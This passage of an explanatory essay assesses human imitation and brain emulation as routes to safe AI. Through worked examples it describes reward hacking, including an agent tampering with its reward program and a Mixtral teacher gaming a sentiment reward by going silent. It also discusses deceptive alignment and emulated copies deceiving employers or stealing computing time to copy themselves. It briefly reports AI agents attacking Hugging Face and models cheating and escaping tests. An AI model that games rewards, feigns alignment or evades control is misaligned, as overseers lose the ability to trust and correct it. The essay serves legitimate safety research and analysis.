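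Nobody has tested the method on a person, and Wyeth describes several obstacles. He thinks the largest is that outside events can affect the person without the learner observing them. If a supplier phones the bookkeeper and the learner has no record of the call, it can only predict her next action by guessing what the supplier said, so it would be learning to model the supplier as well. Training would need a carefully constructed environment where the learner receives everything that affects her. That environment might be odd to live in, and a person who spent months there might not behave as she does at home.

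Wyeth also wants the learner to start from scratch instead of from a large language model, so that it won't begin much more capable than the person it copies. Starting from scratch would greatly increase the data it needs.

### Building human-like reasoning by hand

The AI company Conjecture proposed a third approach in early 2023. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* describes systems that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Engineers would reproduce the steps of human thought without copying neurons. On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, this approach is closest to level 1, the computational module.

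An invoice system of this kind might have separate parts to find the receipt, compare the amounts, decide whether a difference needs explaining, and write to the supplier. If it approved a false invoice, an engineer could check each step to find the one that went wrong. Conjecture calls any part that works for reasons nobody understands "Magic", and planned to use as little of it as possible and keep track of where it was. Some would remain, because many useful judgements are hard to spell out. For example, an experienced bookkeeper can often tell that a receipt looks wrong before she can say why.

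Conjecture contrasts cognitive emulation with brain emulation. An emulated person is as hard to understand as any brain, so people who trust her are trusting the process that made her. Trust in a cognitive emulation would come from being able to understand the system itself. Conjecture's test of success was that an organisation could replace its human workers with cognitive emulations without much change in how it behaved.

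The systems would also lack much of what makes people behave as they do. Conjecture expected that it could largely remove emotions, values and desires, and give the system whatever task the user chose. A cognitive emulation of a bookkeeper would have no daughter to go home to and no reason to worry about its manager's opinion of it. If such concerns are part of why a human bookkeeper refuses to sign a false invoice, the engineers would have to give the emulation another reason to refuse. It is unclear whether an organisation staffed by these systems would pass Conjecture's own test.

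Conjecture withheld most of the technical details, saying that other companies were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. Readers asked what research it was doing and why anyone would choose a slower, more laborious method over ordinary machine learning. Conjecture had conceded that its path to advanced AI would be slower. One reader said the post listed desirable properties without explaining how to achieve them, and the post presented no working system. It is unclear whether Conjecture ever built a system that met the description, so there are no results to compare with those of digital twins or Centaur.

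### How the three compare

| | Behaviour and text | Behaviour and brain recordings | Inspectable steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run behaviour | Centaur sometimes departs from human patterns within 100 choices; no one has followed a twin for months | Untested; the learner would need to capture how the brain changes | Depends on whether engineers include learning, tiredness and changes of mind |
| New situations | Good when they resemble the training data, often poor otherwise | Better in theory, if the learner finds the brain's own process | Easier to foresee, but less like a person wherever the design leaves something out |
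| Fidelity to one individual | Fair on familiar survey topics, weak on new ones | Possibly high, but needs extensive recordings of that person | Not a goal |

For now, a model trained on behaviour and text is the only one of the three that anyone could use as a stand-in. It might answer a bookkeeper's routine email convincingly. Over longer periods, its main weakness is that it has to build on its own earlier choices. Suppose a twin has a 1% chance of acting out of character in each decision, and nothing later corrects its lapses. The chance of at least one lapse in 100 decisions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. One lapse may not matter, but if the twin insults a supplier, the supplier will treat it differently from then on, and the twin will face situations that the bookkeeper would have avoided.

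Brain recordings could help more with new situations and with imitating a particular person, because they contain information that behaviour doesn't reveal. Two bookkeepers might both approve an invoice, one because she has checked it and the other because she is afraid of her manager. They could give identical answers to a survey but would act differently once the manager left. A good enough recording might show the difference beforehand. It would still cover only the situations a person met while being recorded, whereas a faithful scan would also include what she had learned earlier but had not yet had reason to use.

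## Does copying human actions make an AI safe?

The argument for human mimicry is that an AI that copies a person well does only what that person would do in its place. Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let everyone die if they did. An AI that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell from a human. Imitators are trained to be hard to tell from humans, so better training should make this outcome less likely. Better training to maximize a score gives no such assurance, because the highest-scoring policy may be one that no human would follow.

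Nobody has taken over the world, but this is weak evidence about what people want, since they may have been unable to. But an imitator also copies what people do badly. A good copy of a man who wants to rule the world but has no idea how would make the same unworkable plans. The argument is harder to assess if the copy has powers the man never had.

The argument also covers only extinction, not lesser harms, since a good copy of a dishonest bookkeeper will falsify the accounts. It applies only to good copies, so most of the debate is about how an imitator might fail to match the person it copies and how much harm that could do.

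### When the machine can't match the person

In *Against mimicry*, an Arbital essay, Christiano says that having an AI copy human actions would rule out most catastrophes in an unusually simple and robust way. One objection is that it is unclear what a person would do "in the AI's place". He answers that she could operate the AI by remote control while it learned. If she were bad at the task, another AI could help her, and the AI being trained could imitate the two of them together.

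His main objection is that machines and people have different abilities, so a machine can rarely match a person exactly at a complicated task. Someone then has to define what counts as the closest match, and many natural definitions give bad answers.

He gives the example of a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over almost exactly as the person does. Since the person never stacks slowly, the robot matches her most often if it knocks the blocks over every time.

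The KL penalty's measure of distance, D, leads to the same result. For a robot that always fails, the distance from the person is

D = 1 × ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.0

D is infinite for any robot that ever stacks slowly, because the person has zero probability of doing so. Even if she stacked slowly once in a million trials, the robot that matched her most closely would still fail 99.998% of the time.

In the forum discussion *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen replies that a good enough learner will pick up every human skill it can learn. He thinks that wanting it to succeed by other means amounts to wishing for a more capable kind of safe AI. This is a fair answer for a robot that handles blocks, since dropping them makes it useless but harmless. In other tasks, the skill the machine can't copy may be the one that keeps people safe. Suppose a bookkeeper studies each receipt for a minute and approves 95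 out of 100, because the other 5 are forged. An imitator that can't recognise forgeries might wait a minute and then approve 95% of receipts at random. It would match her pace and approval rate but let nearly all the forgeries through.

Christiano concludes that imitation doesn't guarantee that an AI will do only what its user would do, and that users shouldn't want this guarantee. He suggests going back to maximising something, such as a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. The robot could then get credit for stacking slowly. But the designers would again be relying on a score, which the robot might earn in a way they didn't intend.

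### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

An imitator may also go wrong because it hasn't seen enough of the person to know what she would do. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues describe an imitator that asks her in such cases. It works as follows:

1. It starts with a list of possible models of the person, each with a weight for how plausible it is.
2. Whenever the person acts, it uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the models that predicted her action well.
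3. It keeps only the most plausible models. A model qualifies if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it.
4. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models gives.
5. It acts with those probabilities. With whatever probability is left over, it asks the person to choose.

In symbols, the imitator's own probability for action a is

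q(a) = the minimum of m(a) over the models m that it keeps

and it asks with probability 1 − Σ q(a).

Suppose it keeps two models of the bookkeeper.

| | Approve the invoice | Query it | Pay it twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Cautious imitator | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |

The last row adds up to 0.70, so the imitator asks the bookkeeper 30% of the time. It never pays an invoice twice on its own, because one plausible model gives her zero probability of doing so. An ordinary Bayesian imitator that averaged the models with equal weights would pay 1% of invoices twice.

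If one of the models is exactly right, the lowest probability any of them gives an action can't be higher than the person's own. At any one step, an action can then be at most twice as likely as it would be with her in charge, since the imitator's own choices contribute at most her probability and asking her contributes at most the same again. Small differences could still build up over many steps, but the main theorem limits this. An event that would have been very unlikely with the person acting the whole time stays unlikely with the imitator acting instead.

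The imitator also asks less and less often. Cohen and colleagues prove that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking at each step has a finite expected value, even over infinitely many steps. For example, the probability could fall in proportion to 1/√t, from 10% at step 100 to 1% at step 10,000, and the imitator would never stop asking altogether. Earlier theorems about imitation applied only to tasks that restart, as when a driving program gets a new car after every crash. This one applies when mistakes are permanent, as when a sales representative offends a client.

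Cohen and colleagues tried the method in a small simulation of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator considered about half a million models of the travel agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, no client quit. Most steps required no recommendation. The imitator asked for help about 490 times per run, or on roughly 4% of the steps that required a recommendation.

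The theorem has demanding assumptions. The list of models must include an exactly correct model of the person, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often infeasible. The designers must also choose α well. If the correct model starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000 and α is 1 in 100,000, there is at least a 99% chance that the imitator will always keep that model. But nobody knows the starting weight of a model they haven't identified. Finally, the surroundings must respond only to the action taken, regardless of whether the person or the imitator chose it.

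The guarantee is also very loose. With these values, two possible actions and 1,000 steps, the bound is above 1, and so rules nothing out, unless the person's own probability has more than 100 million zeros after the decimal point. The theorem shows that a cautious imitator can preserve a person's restraint in principle, but nobody could use it to estimate the risk from a real imitator.

### What happens when a reward is added

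Most of today's agents aren't pure imitators, because developers also train them on rewards, sometimes with a KL penalty. If the penalty has strength b, the best policy follows the same rule as for Diplodocus, the Diplomacy agent, and gives each action a probability proportional to

p × e^(r/b)

where p is the imitator's probability for the action and r is its reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret p as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) explains that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic check, though practical training methods only approximate it.

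Suppose an office agent can do its intended work, idle, or tamper with the program that awards its points. With b = 10, the formula gives these results:

| Action | Reward r | Imitator's p | p × e^(r/10) | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended work | 8 | 0.95 | 2.114 | 48.4% |
| Idling | 1 | 0.0499 | 0.055 | 1.3% |
| Tampering | 100 | 0.0001 | 2.203 | 50.4% |

The agent tampers about half the time, while the imitator would tamper only once in 10,000 decisions. Tampering earns 92 points more than working, which multiplies the odds of tampering by e^9.2, or about 9,900. This almost exactly offsets the imitator's odds of 9,500 to 1 in favor of working.

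Now suppose that the person it imitates would really tamper only once in a trillion decisions (p = 10⁻¹²), and that she works 95% of the time and idles the rest. If the designers could put her true probabilities into the formula, the same reward and penalty would produce an agent that tampers about once in 100 million decisions.

The imitator was an excellent copy by the measure that imitation training usually minimises. The distance from the person to the imitator was only 0.0001 nats (the unit of D when the formula uses natural logarithms). But the penalty was based on the distance from the rewarded agent to the imitator, which was about 4 nats. At b = 10, the penalty was 40 points, while the agent's average reward was 54. The agent's distance from the real person was about 13 nats. A penalty based on that distance would have been 132 points, which exceeds the reward and would have made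 tampering not worthwhile.

Errors of this size are easy to make. An imitator might be 99% sure that a person never tampers and give the remaining 1% to a model in which she tampers 1% of the time. The weighted average is a tampering probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, the figure in the table.

With a stronger penalty of b = 20, the agent tampers about 1% of the time, but it also has less freedom to improve on the imitator in useful ways. Some training methods weaken the penalty by periodically replacing the original imitator with the agent's latest policy and measuring distance from that policy instead. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), doing this k times should have the same effect as dividing b by k. Two rounds would raise tampering to 99.99% in the example. Even if training had started from the person's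 true probabilities, tampering would reach 1 in 10,000 after two rounds and about a half after three. The paper's experiments only partly support the equivalence. Replacing the imitator and lowering b had similar effects on the reward used in training, but replacing the imitator gave significantly better results on the true reward.

### Why more human data may not fix it

In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result for an idealised Bayesian imitator. They assume the reward is imperfect, so a policy that nearly maximises it would be dangerous. They show that such a policy can be quite close to the imitator, however safe the imitated people are.

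In the proof, every model that fits the people's past behaviour has a counterpart that behaves identically until something unprecedented happens, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. Past data fits both models equally well because it doesn't include the event. The second model needs only a slightly longer program, so an imitator that favours short programs has to give it non-negligible weight. If the change adds 20 bits, for example, that weight is about a millionth of the first model's. An agent that earns reward can wait for the event and then follow the second model, and it incurs the penalty for switching only once.

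More data about people would rule out some of these switches, but other simple events would still be unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues prove that the safe size for the penalty's limit grows extremely slowly as the data grows. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text, using conversations between a teacher and a student. One copy of Mixtral wrote the student's replies, and an agent that started from the same model wrote the teacher's. A separate program rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. The researchers limited the agent's total distance from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation, rather than applying a fixed penalty.

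With a limit of 20, the agent acting as the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the rating program gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. It used most of its limit in the first few turns, and staying silent after that used very little. With a limit of 10, the agent used nearly all of it on the spacing change and couldn't keep the conversation silent throughout.

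The teaching got worse as the limit rose. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations, it judged the original model better than the 10-nat agent in about 85% of cases, and the 10-nat agent better than the 20-nat agent in about 82%. Empty replies were about as common in longer conversations as in shorter ones with the 10-nat limit, and more common in longer conversations with the 20-nat limit.

Roughly speaking, a limit of 10 nats lets an agent settle on behaviour that the model would produce in one out of about 22,000 (e¹⁰) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent while a student said things like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from the model's imitation of it, as in the tampering example.

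The experiment was small, with three successful runs at each limit, and the judge was itself an AI model. Cohen and colleagues say that both the model and the training were too weak to show the full failure described by their theorem. The theorem relies on a behaviour being simple because it earns the highest reward, but silence isn't simple for that reason. Still, the results show that a reward can make a model habitually do something an imitator would rarely do, even under a fairly strict limit.

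The proposed solution is to measure the agent's distance from a cautious imitator that asks for help. If the correct model of the person is among those the imitator keeps, the imitator's probability of tampering can't exceed the person's, so any limit on that distance is at least as strict as one based on the person's true behaviour. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a large language model. A system that followed this rule would also sometimes have to stop and ask for help, and it might lack some superhuman abilities.

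### Does predicting a person take more ability than being one?

Yudkowsky worries instead that a very good imitator would be more capable than the people it imitates. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he argues that predicting each next word of all the text on the internet could take more intelligence than any of its writers had.

For example, the internet probably contains lists that give the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Someone can write such a line by choosing 83 and 97 and multiplying them to get 8,051. A program that predicts the line in order sees 8,051 first, so it has to factor that number to predict the rest. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer. Similarly, a chemist can report the result of a year-long experiment, but the program has to guess it from her description of the method.

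Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if systems trained to copy human actions thought like humans. If he is right, they might act like people in familiar situations but differently in unfamiliar ones. Wyeth proposes using brain recordings, partly in an attempt to make predicting a person no harder than being that person.

Training keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level, but a given system may not have acquired it. For example, a program that can't factor a number can spread its probability over many possible answers and get a slightly worse score. Yudkowsky added in 2023 that a program able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. But that ability would lead to a catastrophe only if something inside the program used it for its own ends.

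Cohen and Hutter accept that a good imitator can plan, but they don't think it follows that the imitator will act on its plans. A planning routine must be given a goal, a set of possible actions and a description of their effects. To imitate a woman who wants to manufacture computers, a program might simulate how she would plan her emails and payments. The routine only outputs a plan, and no computers get made unless something sends the emails and makes the payments. The program also only needs to simulate human planning, which is fairly good but a bit lazy, rather than find the best plan imaginable.

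This is a good answer for a system that only predicts. It is less reassuring if developers then reward the system for results, because that training could teach it to use the same planning ability to earn the reward.

### Could an imitator only be pretending?

Another argument is that a system could imitate people throughout its training in order to do something else later, which AI researchers call deceptive alignment. Evan Hubinger and colleagues made this argument in a 2019 paper, but claimed only that this might happen. Cohen and Hutter say that the paper's examples concern agents trained on rewards, and they restate the argument for imitators.

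In their version, training could produce two kinds of neural network that fit the data equally well. One works out what a human would do and then does it. The other contains a planner with a goal of its own. The planner realises that the network is in training and that training will alter the planner if the network imitates badly. It therefore lets the network imitate well until training ends, then pursues its own goal. Developers can't tell from examples of good imitation which kind of network they have.

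Cohen and Hutter first reply that the planner would need very particular beliefs. It would have to think of itself as part of a program on Earth that will still exist after the next round of training, and it would have to care what happens then. Training rewards accurate predictions of human actions, and a planner could help produce those while treating each calculation as its whole world. Cohen and Hutter add that the data contain nothing about what a planner should count as "itself".

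This reply may be weaker for language models, because they learn from text that describes how developers train and test AI. Cohen and Hutter would answer that a program can model much of the world without modeling how its own calculations affect it. Whether a planner inside a large network would model those effects is an empirical question that their argument doesn't settle.

Their second reply is that training should weaken the planner or put that part of the network to better use. One part of the deceptive network must work out what a human would do, and during training the planner's only useful job is to approve the result. A fixed "yes" would do that job just as well, and training constantly adjusts the network's parts to improve its predictions. The planner can't prevent this, because it can only approve the result or make the predictions worse.

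Cohen and Hutter don't claim this is conclusive. In some networks the planner and the imitating part might share the same components, which would make the planner harder to remove. They still expect it to decay, just as a network trained to recognise both pictures and music would lose its ability to recognise music if it were then trained only on pictures.

### Four other arguments

Cohen and Hutter also respond to four other arguments, from Yudkowsky, Christiano, the AI researcher David Krueger, and gwern.

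| Argument | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: good prediction requires choosing what to think about, and whatever makes that choice might seize control of the world to predict better. | Its choices have only ever affected the calculation, so the simplest view of their effects stops there. |
| Christiano: a predictor might take seriously the idea that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing its data and will later slip in a harmful "mistake". | This adds needless complications to a simpler explanation, which is that the data comes straight from the world those beings would be copying. |
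| Krueger: "achieve this goal in the best possible way" is a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would", so an imitator might learn the wrong one. | Human behaviour as a whole is plainly not the best possible, and a system able to take over the world could tell the difference. |
| gwern: an imitator of text might conclude that it is in a story about an AI that takes over, and continue the story. | A human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of one would write fiction, not a plan that works. |

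Some of the people they answer don't consider the risk likely. Christiano thinks his argument is only possibly correct, and gwern thinks his is only plausible enough to discuss.

Krueger defended his argument in *Just Imitate Humans?*. Cohen had said that a learner would quickly reject the idea that a person was a ruthless, superhuman planner, because the person never acted like one. Krueger called this a very good argument, but he was picturing a neural network, which doesn't weigh every hypothesis as an ideal Bayesian learner would. He suggested that a network might suddenly learn to plan in general and only later learn the limits and quirks of human planning, and that it could be dangerous in between. Cohen and Hutter's reply describes how a well-trained imitator should eventually behave, so it doesn't fully answer a worry about the middle of training.

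### Which replies depend on good generalisation

The basic case for mimicry depends entirely on the imitator generalising well, which means acting as the person would in situations that weren't in its training data. Few people have ever had the passwords to a thousand companies' computers, so an imitator that obtained them would have almost no examples to follow.

The replies to Krueger and gwern also depend on the imitator learning that a human is choosing all these actions, and continuing to apply this when the situation changes. Existing imitators don't always do so. Centaur failed to switch buttons when it played by itself. This was harmless, but it shows that a model can predict people accurately in testing and still behave unlike a human afterwards.

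The answer to Yudkowsky's point about planning requires only that nothing connects a simulated plan to real actions. The second answer to deceptive alignment depends on how training changes a network, and the answer to Christiano's strange beings depends on which explanations are simplest. Unusually, better generalisation might weaken the answer about choosing what to think about, because a part of the program could work out, without ever having seen it happen, that its choices can affect the computer and the world outside. That part would then no longer fit Cohen and Hutter's description.

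The cautious imitator is less exposed to this problem because it can ask for help in unfamiliar situations. But it will detect that a situation is unfamiliar only if the models it considers plausible disagree about what the person would do. If they all make the same wrong prediction, it will go ahead without asking.

Agents that can do serious harm may also arrive before imitators that generalise well enough to be used in their place. A participant in *Just Imitate Humans?* argued that an imitator accurate enough to be safe would need far more data about people than a dangerous agent would. An agent can learn chess without knowing anything about people, while an imitator has to learn many details about them because nobody knows which ones matter for safety. Cohen answered that an agent would also need a good model of human strategic thinking to take over the world. The other participant replied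 that a safe imitator would have to model human values accurately as well, whereas a dangerous agent would only need to know that people would oppose it.

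## Would an emulated person stay trustworthy when copied, sped up or given power?

A faithful emulation of an honest bookkeeper would be honest wherever the bookkeeper would be. But she has only ever been one person, living at the same speed as her colleagues, with a manager who could dismiss her. An emulation is software, so its owners could run it faster, copy it, delete it or edit it, and they might put it in charge of things no bookkeeper has controlled. The emulation would still do what she would do in that position, but neither she nor anyone else knows what that is.

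### Bostrom's three reasons

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers three reasons why emulation might be a safer route to advanced AI than designing a mind from scratch. People might understand emulations better, emulations would inherit human motives, and the change from human to machine intelligence might be slower (a "slower takeoff"), leaving more time to correct mistakes.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours explains the first reason by noting that people have a huge amount of experience with human minds. An employer, for example, can recognise resentment in a bookkeeper and ask her old colleagues about her. But that experience comes from people with ordinary bodies and lives, so it would become less useful as an emulation's circumstances grew stranger.

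The second reason depends on how good human nature is. People are often kind, but they can also be aggressive and hungry for power, and a faithful copy would have those traits too. 80,000 Hours adds that even good motives might not survive in an alien digital environment. In a discussion of *Superintelligence 27: Pathways and enablers*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader suggested emulating elephants instead, because they are intelligent and don't hunt or make war, but another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

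Bostrom doubts the third reason. Emulations would probably use computing power less efficiently than other AI, so there might be fewer spare computers for them to take over suddenly. They might also surpass people only in speed and numbers, whereas an AI could combine all the available computers into one enormous mind. But the reading group's notes suggest that progress in emulation could be unusually abrupt if a mostly correct model of the brain did no useful work while the finished model could do almost any job.

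Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. Computers have improved a great deal since then, so some of that advantage is already gone.

### Would an emulation care about its original?

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth makes two claims about how an emulation would treat the person it came from. The weaker claim is that a typical emulation would care about that person at least a little. If it gained control of the world, it would protect her, try to improve her life, and not want any successor to take her apart for raw materials. The stronger claim is that near-perfect alignment is possible, meaning an emulation could act entirely to achieve what the original wanted before the scan, even at its own expense.

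Wyeth is confident in the weaker claim and thinks the stronger one is roughly true of some people but not others. He accepts that torture could turn almost any emulation against its original.

The weaker claim is plausible, since most people wish themselves well and the emulation would remember being her. But it gives other people little reassurance, because an emulated tyrant might look after only the original tyrant. Wyeth advocates aligning an AI only with one particular person, and doesn't believe there is a shared set of "human values" it could follow instead. A destructive scan would also leave no living original to protect, so the emulation's concern would have to extend to her family, her wishes or strangers. Wyeth's proposal, which uses brain recordings, would leave her alive.

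Wyeth also worries that as an emulation grows apart from its original, near-perfect alignment would eventually decay, he suspects into the weaker kind or worse. One reader said that his own values had changed in the past ten years and that a fast copy of him would quickly diverge. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse such changes, and that he feels protective of his younger self. The reader answered that people naturally approve of the values they currently hold, and that the younger self might not have agreed.

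Wyeth's affection for his younger self supports the weaker claim more than the stronger one, which requires an emulation to keep serving what the original wanted on the day of the scan. Most people who are fond of their younger selves no longer try to carry out the plans they had then.

### Running faster

At higher speeds, this drift takes less calendar time. An emulation gains ten years of experience in two years at 5 times normal speed, and in less than four days at 1,000 times. At the higher of those speeds, her employers might be relying on a character reference written last week, even though she has lived at least another decade since then.

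Speed also weakens supervision. If an emulated bookkeeper ran 100 times faster than her human manager, his daily check of the books would come only once every 100 days of her experience. If she sent him a question and he replied in 10 minutes, she would have waited nearly 17 hours. Even a conscientious bookkeeper might start making the decisions herself because asking was so tedious.

Wyeth concedes that running an emulation 10,000 times faster than everything around it could drive it insane, but thinks any competent scheme would avoid this. Engineers could run several people at the same speed for company, or pause them while they waited for replies.

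The first emulations are unlikely to run at extreme speeds. If the model updates every tenth of a millisecond of brain time, the computers have 20 microseconds to finish each update at 5 times normal speed. At 100 times, they have one microsecond, which is about as long as a single exchange of messages takes across a fast computer network. The first emulations might therefore run a few times faster than people at most, and possibly much slower.

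### Many copies of one person

Copies of one person fail together. If a firm hires 20 different bookkeepers, and each independently has a 10% chance of accepting a certain bribe, the chance that at least one accepts is 88%, and the chance that all 20 do is one in 10²⁰. With 20 copies of one such bookkeeper, all in the same state and facing the same offer, there is a 90% chance that none accepts and a 10% chance that they all do. The expected number of bribe-takers is two in either case, but 20 different people would probably include someone honest enough to report the others.

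On the other hand, the firm could test one copy with a fake bribe before employing the rest. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how such testing could produce a workforce with known motives. The firm saves an emulation's state, then runs copies of it through psychological tests and staged situations while observing the software directly. Once satisfied, it starts as many copies as it needs from the saved state. Each works only briefly, and a fresh copy replaces it before experience can change its values.

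This would largely prevent drift, but the copies couldn't keep what they learned. For longer jobs, Shulman suggests saving a new state after the emulation has learned what it needs. Each new state might have slightly different values, so the employer would presumably have to repeat the tests.

The arrangement also depends on copies that accept deletion. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. He thinks some people already hold views that would let them accept deletion. Someone who believes survival depends on psychological continuity might regard it as no worse than forgetting a night of drinking, provided a copy from the previous evening carried on. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier might accept death.

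Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third leaned towards saying that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer towards saying that the traveller dies. As Shulman notes, the question was about a person's successor, whereas a copy facing deletion has to accept being outlived by a sibling copy. People's answers to a questionnaire may also be a poor guide to how they would behave when about to be deleted. A copy that wanted to live would have a strong reason to deceive its employer, even if the original person was honest.

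### Selection for productivity

Shulman builds on an economic argument by Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* applies standard theories from the natural and social sciences to a world full of emulations. As long as an emulation can earn more than it costs to rent the computers it runs on, somebody will profit by making another copy. The copies compete for work and for computers, so wages fall and rents rise until an emulation earns just enough to keep itself running. Emulations that are even slightly less productive then can't pay for the computers they need.

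An emulated person's willingness to be deleted would be a large advantage. An employer could save an emulated bookkeeper's state when she was most alert, start a copy whenever an invoice came in, and delete it an hour later, before it got tired or bored. Shulman estimates that this could multiply output on short tasks several times over.

Even a much smaller advantage would transform the population. If one emulation in 1,000 accepted deletion, and their number grew 10% faster than the rest in each round of copying, they would be the majority after 73 rounds. The population could end up very unlike humanity even if every copy were perfectly faithful to its original, because employers had favored the people who suited them when choosing whom to copy.

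Governments could regulate copying, but Shulman expects countries that did so to fall behind those that didn't. His argument assumes that emulations are cheap and that nothing else does their work more cheaply. By one estimate, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 emulations. If other kinds of AI took most of the jobs first, competition would shape those systems rather than emulations.

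### Editing the mind

Owners could alter an emulation's brain in ways that imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most such experiments to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but thinks a few might make it more productive. Hanson assumes an emulation can be tweaked in only a limited number of ways. If he is right, editing would be less dangerous, at least at first.

Competition could push emulations to accept risky edits. Workers who refused an edit that raised productivity but risked insanity or altered values might be unable to pay for the computers they run on. Shulman warns that repeated edits of this kind could produce a population that earlier people and emulations would have thought worthless.

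Even without competition, an emulation that edits herself changes the person who will judge the next edit. The bookkeeper might reduce her anxiety to work faster, although anxiety was one reason she checked each receipt twice. She would then be calmer and see less to worry about when considering the next change. Each change could seem reasonable to her when she approved it, yet the changes could add up to a result the original would have refused. Engineers could ask a copy made from the original scan to review each change, but the copy might struggle to understand a version of herself that had become much cleverer.

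Wyeth thinks an emulation could become more capable in some fairly safe ways. She could write ordinary software tools she understood, and her values would stay the same. He doubts this would be enough to keep up with other AI. She would also have to become more rational, and how to do that without losing her values is an open research problem.

### Holding power

An employer can fire a dishonest bookkeeper, and a dictator's soldiers and officials might refuse an order. An emulated person with enough copies could do the soldiers' and officials' jobs herself. Shulman imagines billions of copies of a few saved states staffing an army, a civil service and a police force, with perhaps one officer for every resident. They could protect a liberal constitution or maintain a dictatorship permanently. 80,000 Hours points out that digital people, unlike human dictators, wouldn't age, so any values they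 imposed could last a very long time.

A superorganism might also be harder to deter from war. Shulman describes two powers, each able to destroy the other in a first strike but certain to lose 90% of its own population in return. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism could replace its lost copies using the computers it captured.

The same abilities could help keep the peace. Two countries that distrusted each other could send joint inspection teams of emulations and reset the inspectors after each visit, so that they took no military secrets home. Shulman thinks emulations might use such methods to form a world authority and control competition. Whether that would be good depends on who the emulations are, and he recommends selecting and testing the earliest ones very carefully.

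Some of Wyeth's readers were less hopeful. One had met a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, and thought a superintelligence faithful to such a man would be as dangerous as a hostile machine. Another feared that people would abuse emulations undetected on private servers. Wyeth replied that he would emulate more than ten people once the technology was well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the decent majority could enforce rules together, much as people do now.

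That would work only if no emulation got far ahead before the others could respond. Computer security would matter a great deal, because an emulation that could steal computing time could copy itself without permission. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computers, but could destabilise world politics if they can't. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests this protection isn't yet reliable.

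### Competition from other AI

Some sceptics doubt that even faithful emulations would help as advanced AI arrives. Supporters have suggested copying trusted people to do urgent work, gradually making an emulated person superintelligent, or studying one as a working example of human values.

Cost is a strong argument against the first use. At the estimated $40,000 an hour, an emulation running at five times normal speed would cost $8,000 per hour of work, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The same computers could run more than 1,000 copies of a leading AI model. Emulations would therefore make sense only for work that specifically needed a human, and plenty of living humans could do that work. Living people can also answer questions about their values without having their brains sliced and scanned.

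The sceptics also question whether an emulation would be more trustworthy than other AI. Developers can examine the inside of a language model, and they put far more effort into training and testing it than anyone puts into testing a person. Small errors in an emulation's brain chemistry might make it act as if it were drunk. Making it much cleverer would be a bigger change than any drug, and the effects might be harder to interpret than those of changing an artificial system.

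This comparison is too favourable to language models. Developers can inspect them in great detail and still find them cheating and breaking out of tests. An emulation would be software too, so engineers could record every simulated neuron, which they can't do with a living person. But the sceptics are right that Wyeth's weaker claim doesn't settle whether people could rely on an emulation, because it could care sincerely about its original and still be too unstable or too expensive.

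One of Wyeth's readers asked what would happen if one company used only emulated people while a rival built minds that could hold a million items in working memory instead of about seven. Wyeth answered that governments might ban reckless designs, or that emulations might learn to improve themselves safely. He admits that emulations would probably gain less from extra computing power than today's AI models do. His best hope is that the world pauses more dangerous AI research while emulated researchers work out how to make advanced AI safe. The sceptics think this pause is unlikely, because everyone would have to give up systems that are already better and easier to improve.

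If emulation came first, other AI would probably follow. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon says that emulation might help people build safe AI but isn't a stable end point. Bostrom also warns of a second transition, from emulations to something more powerful.

For example, suppose that advanced AI would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe if it arrived first, and that emulation would carry a 5% risk of its own. For emulation to be worth doing first, it would have to reduce the later risk x enough that

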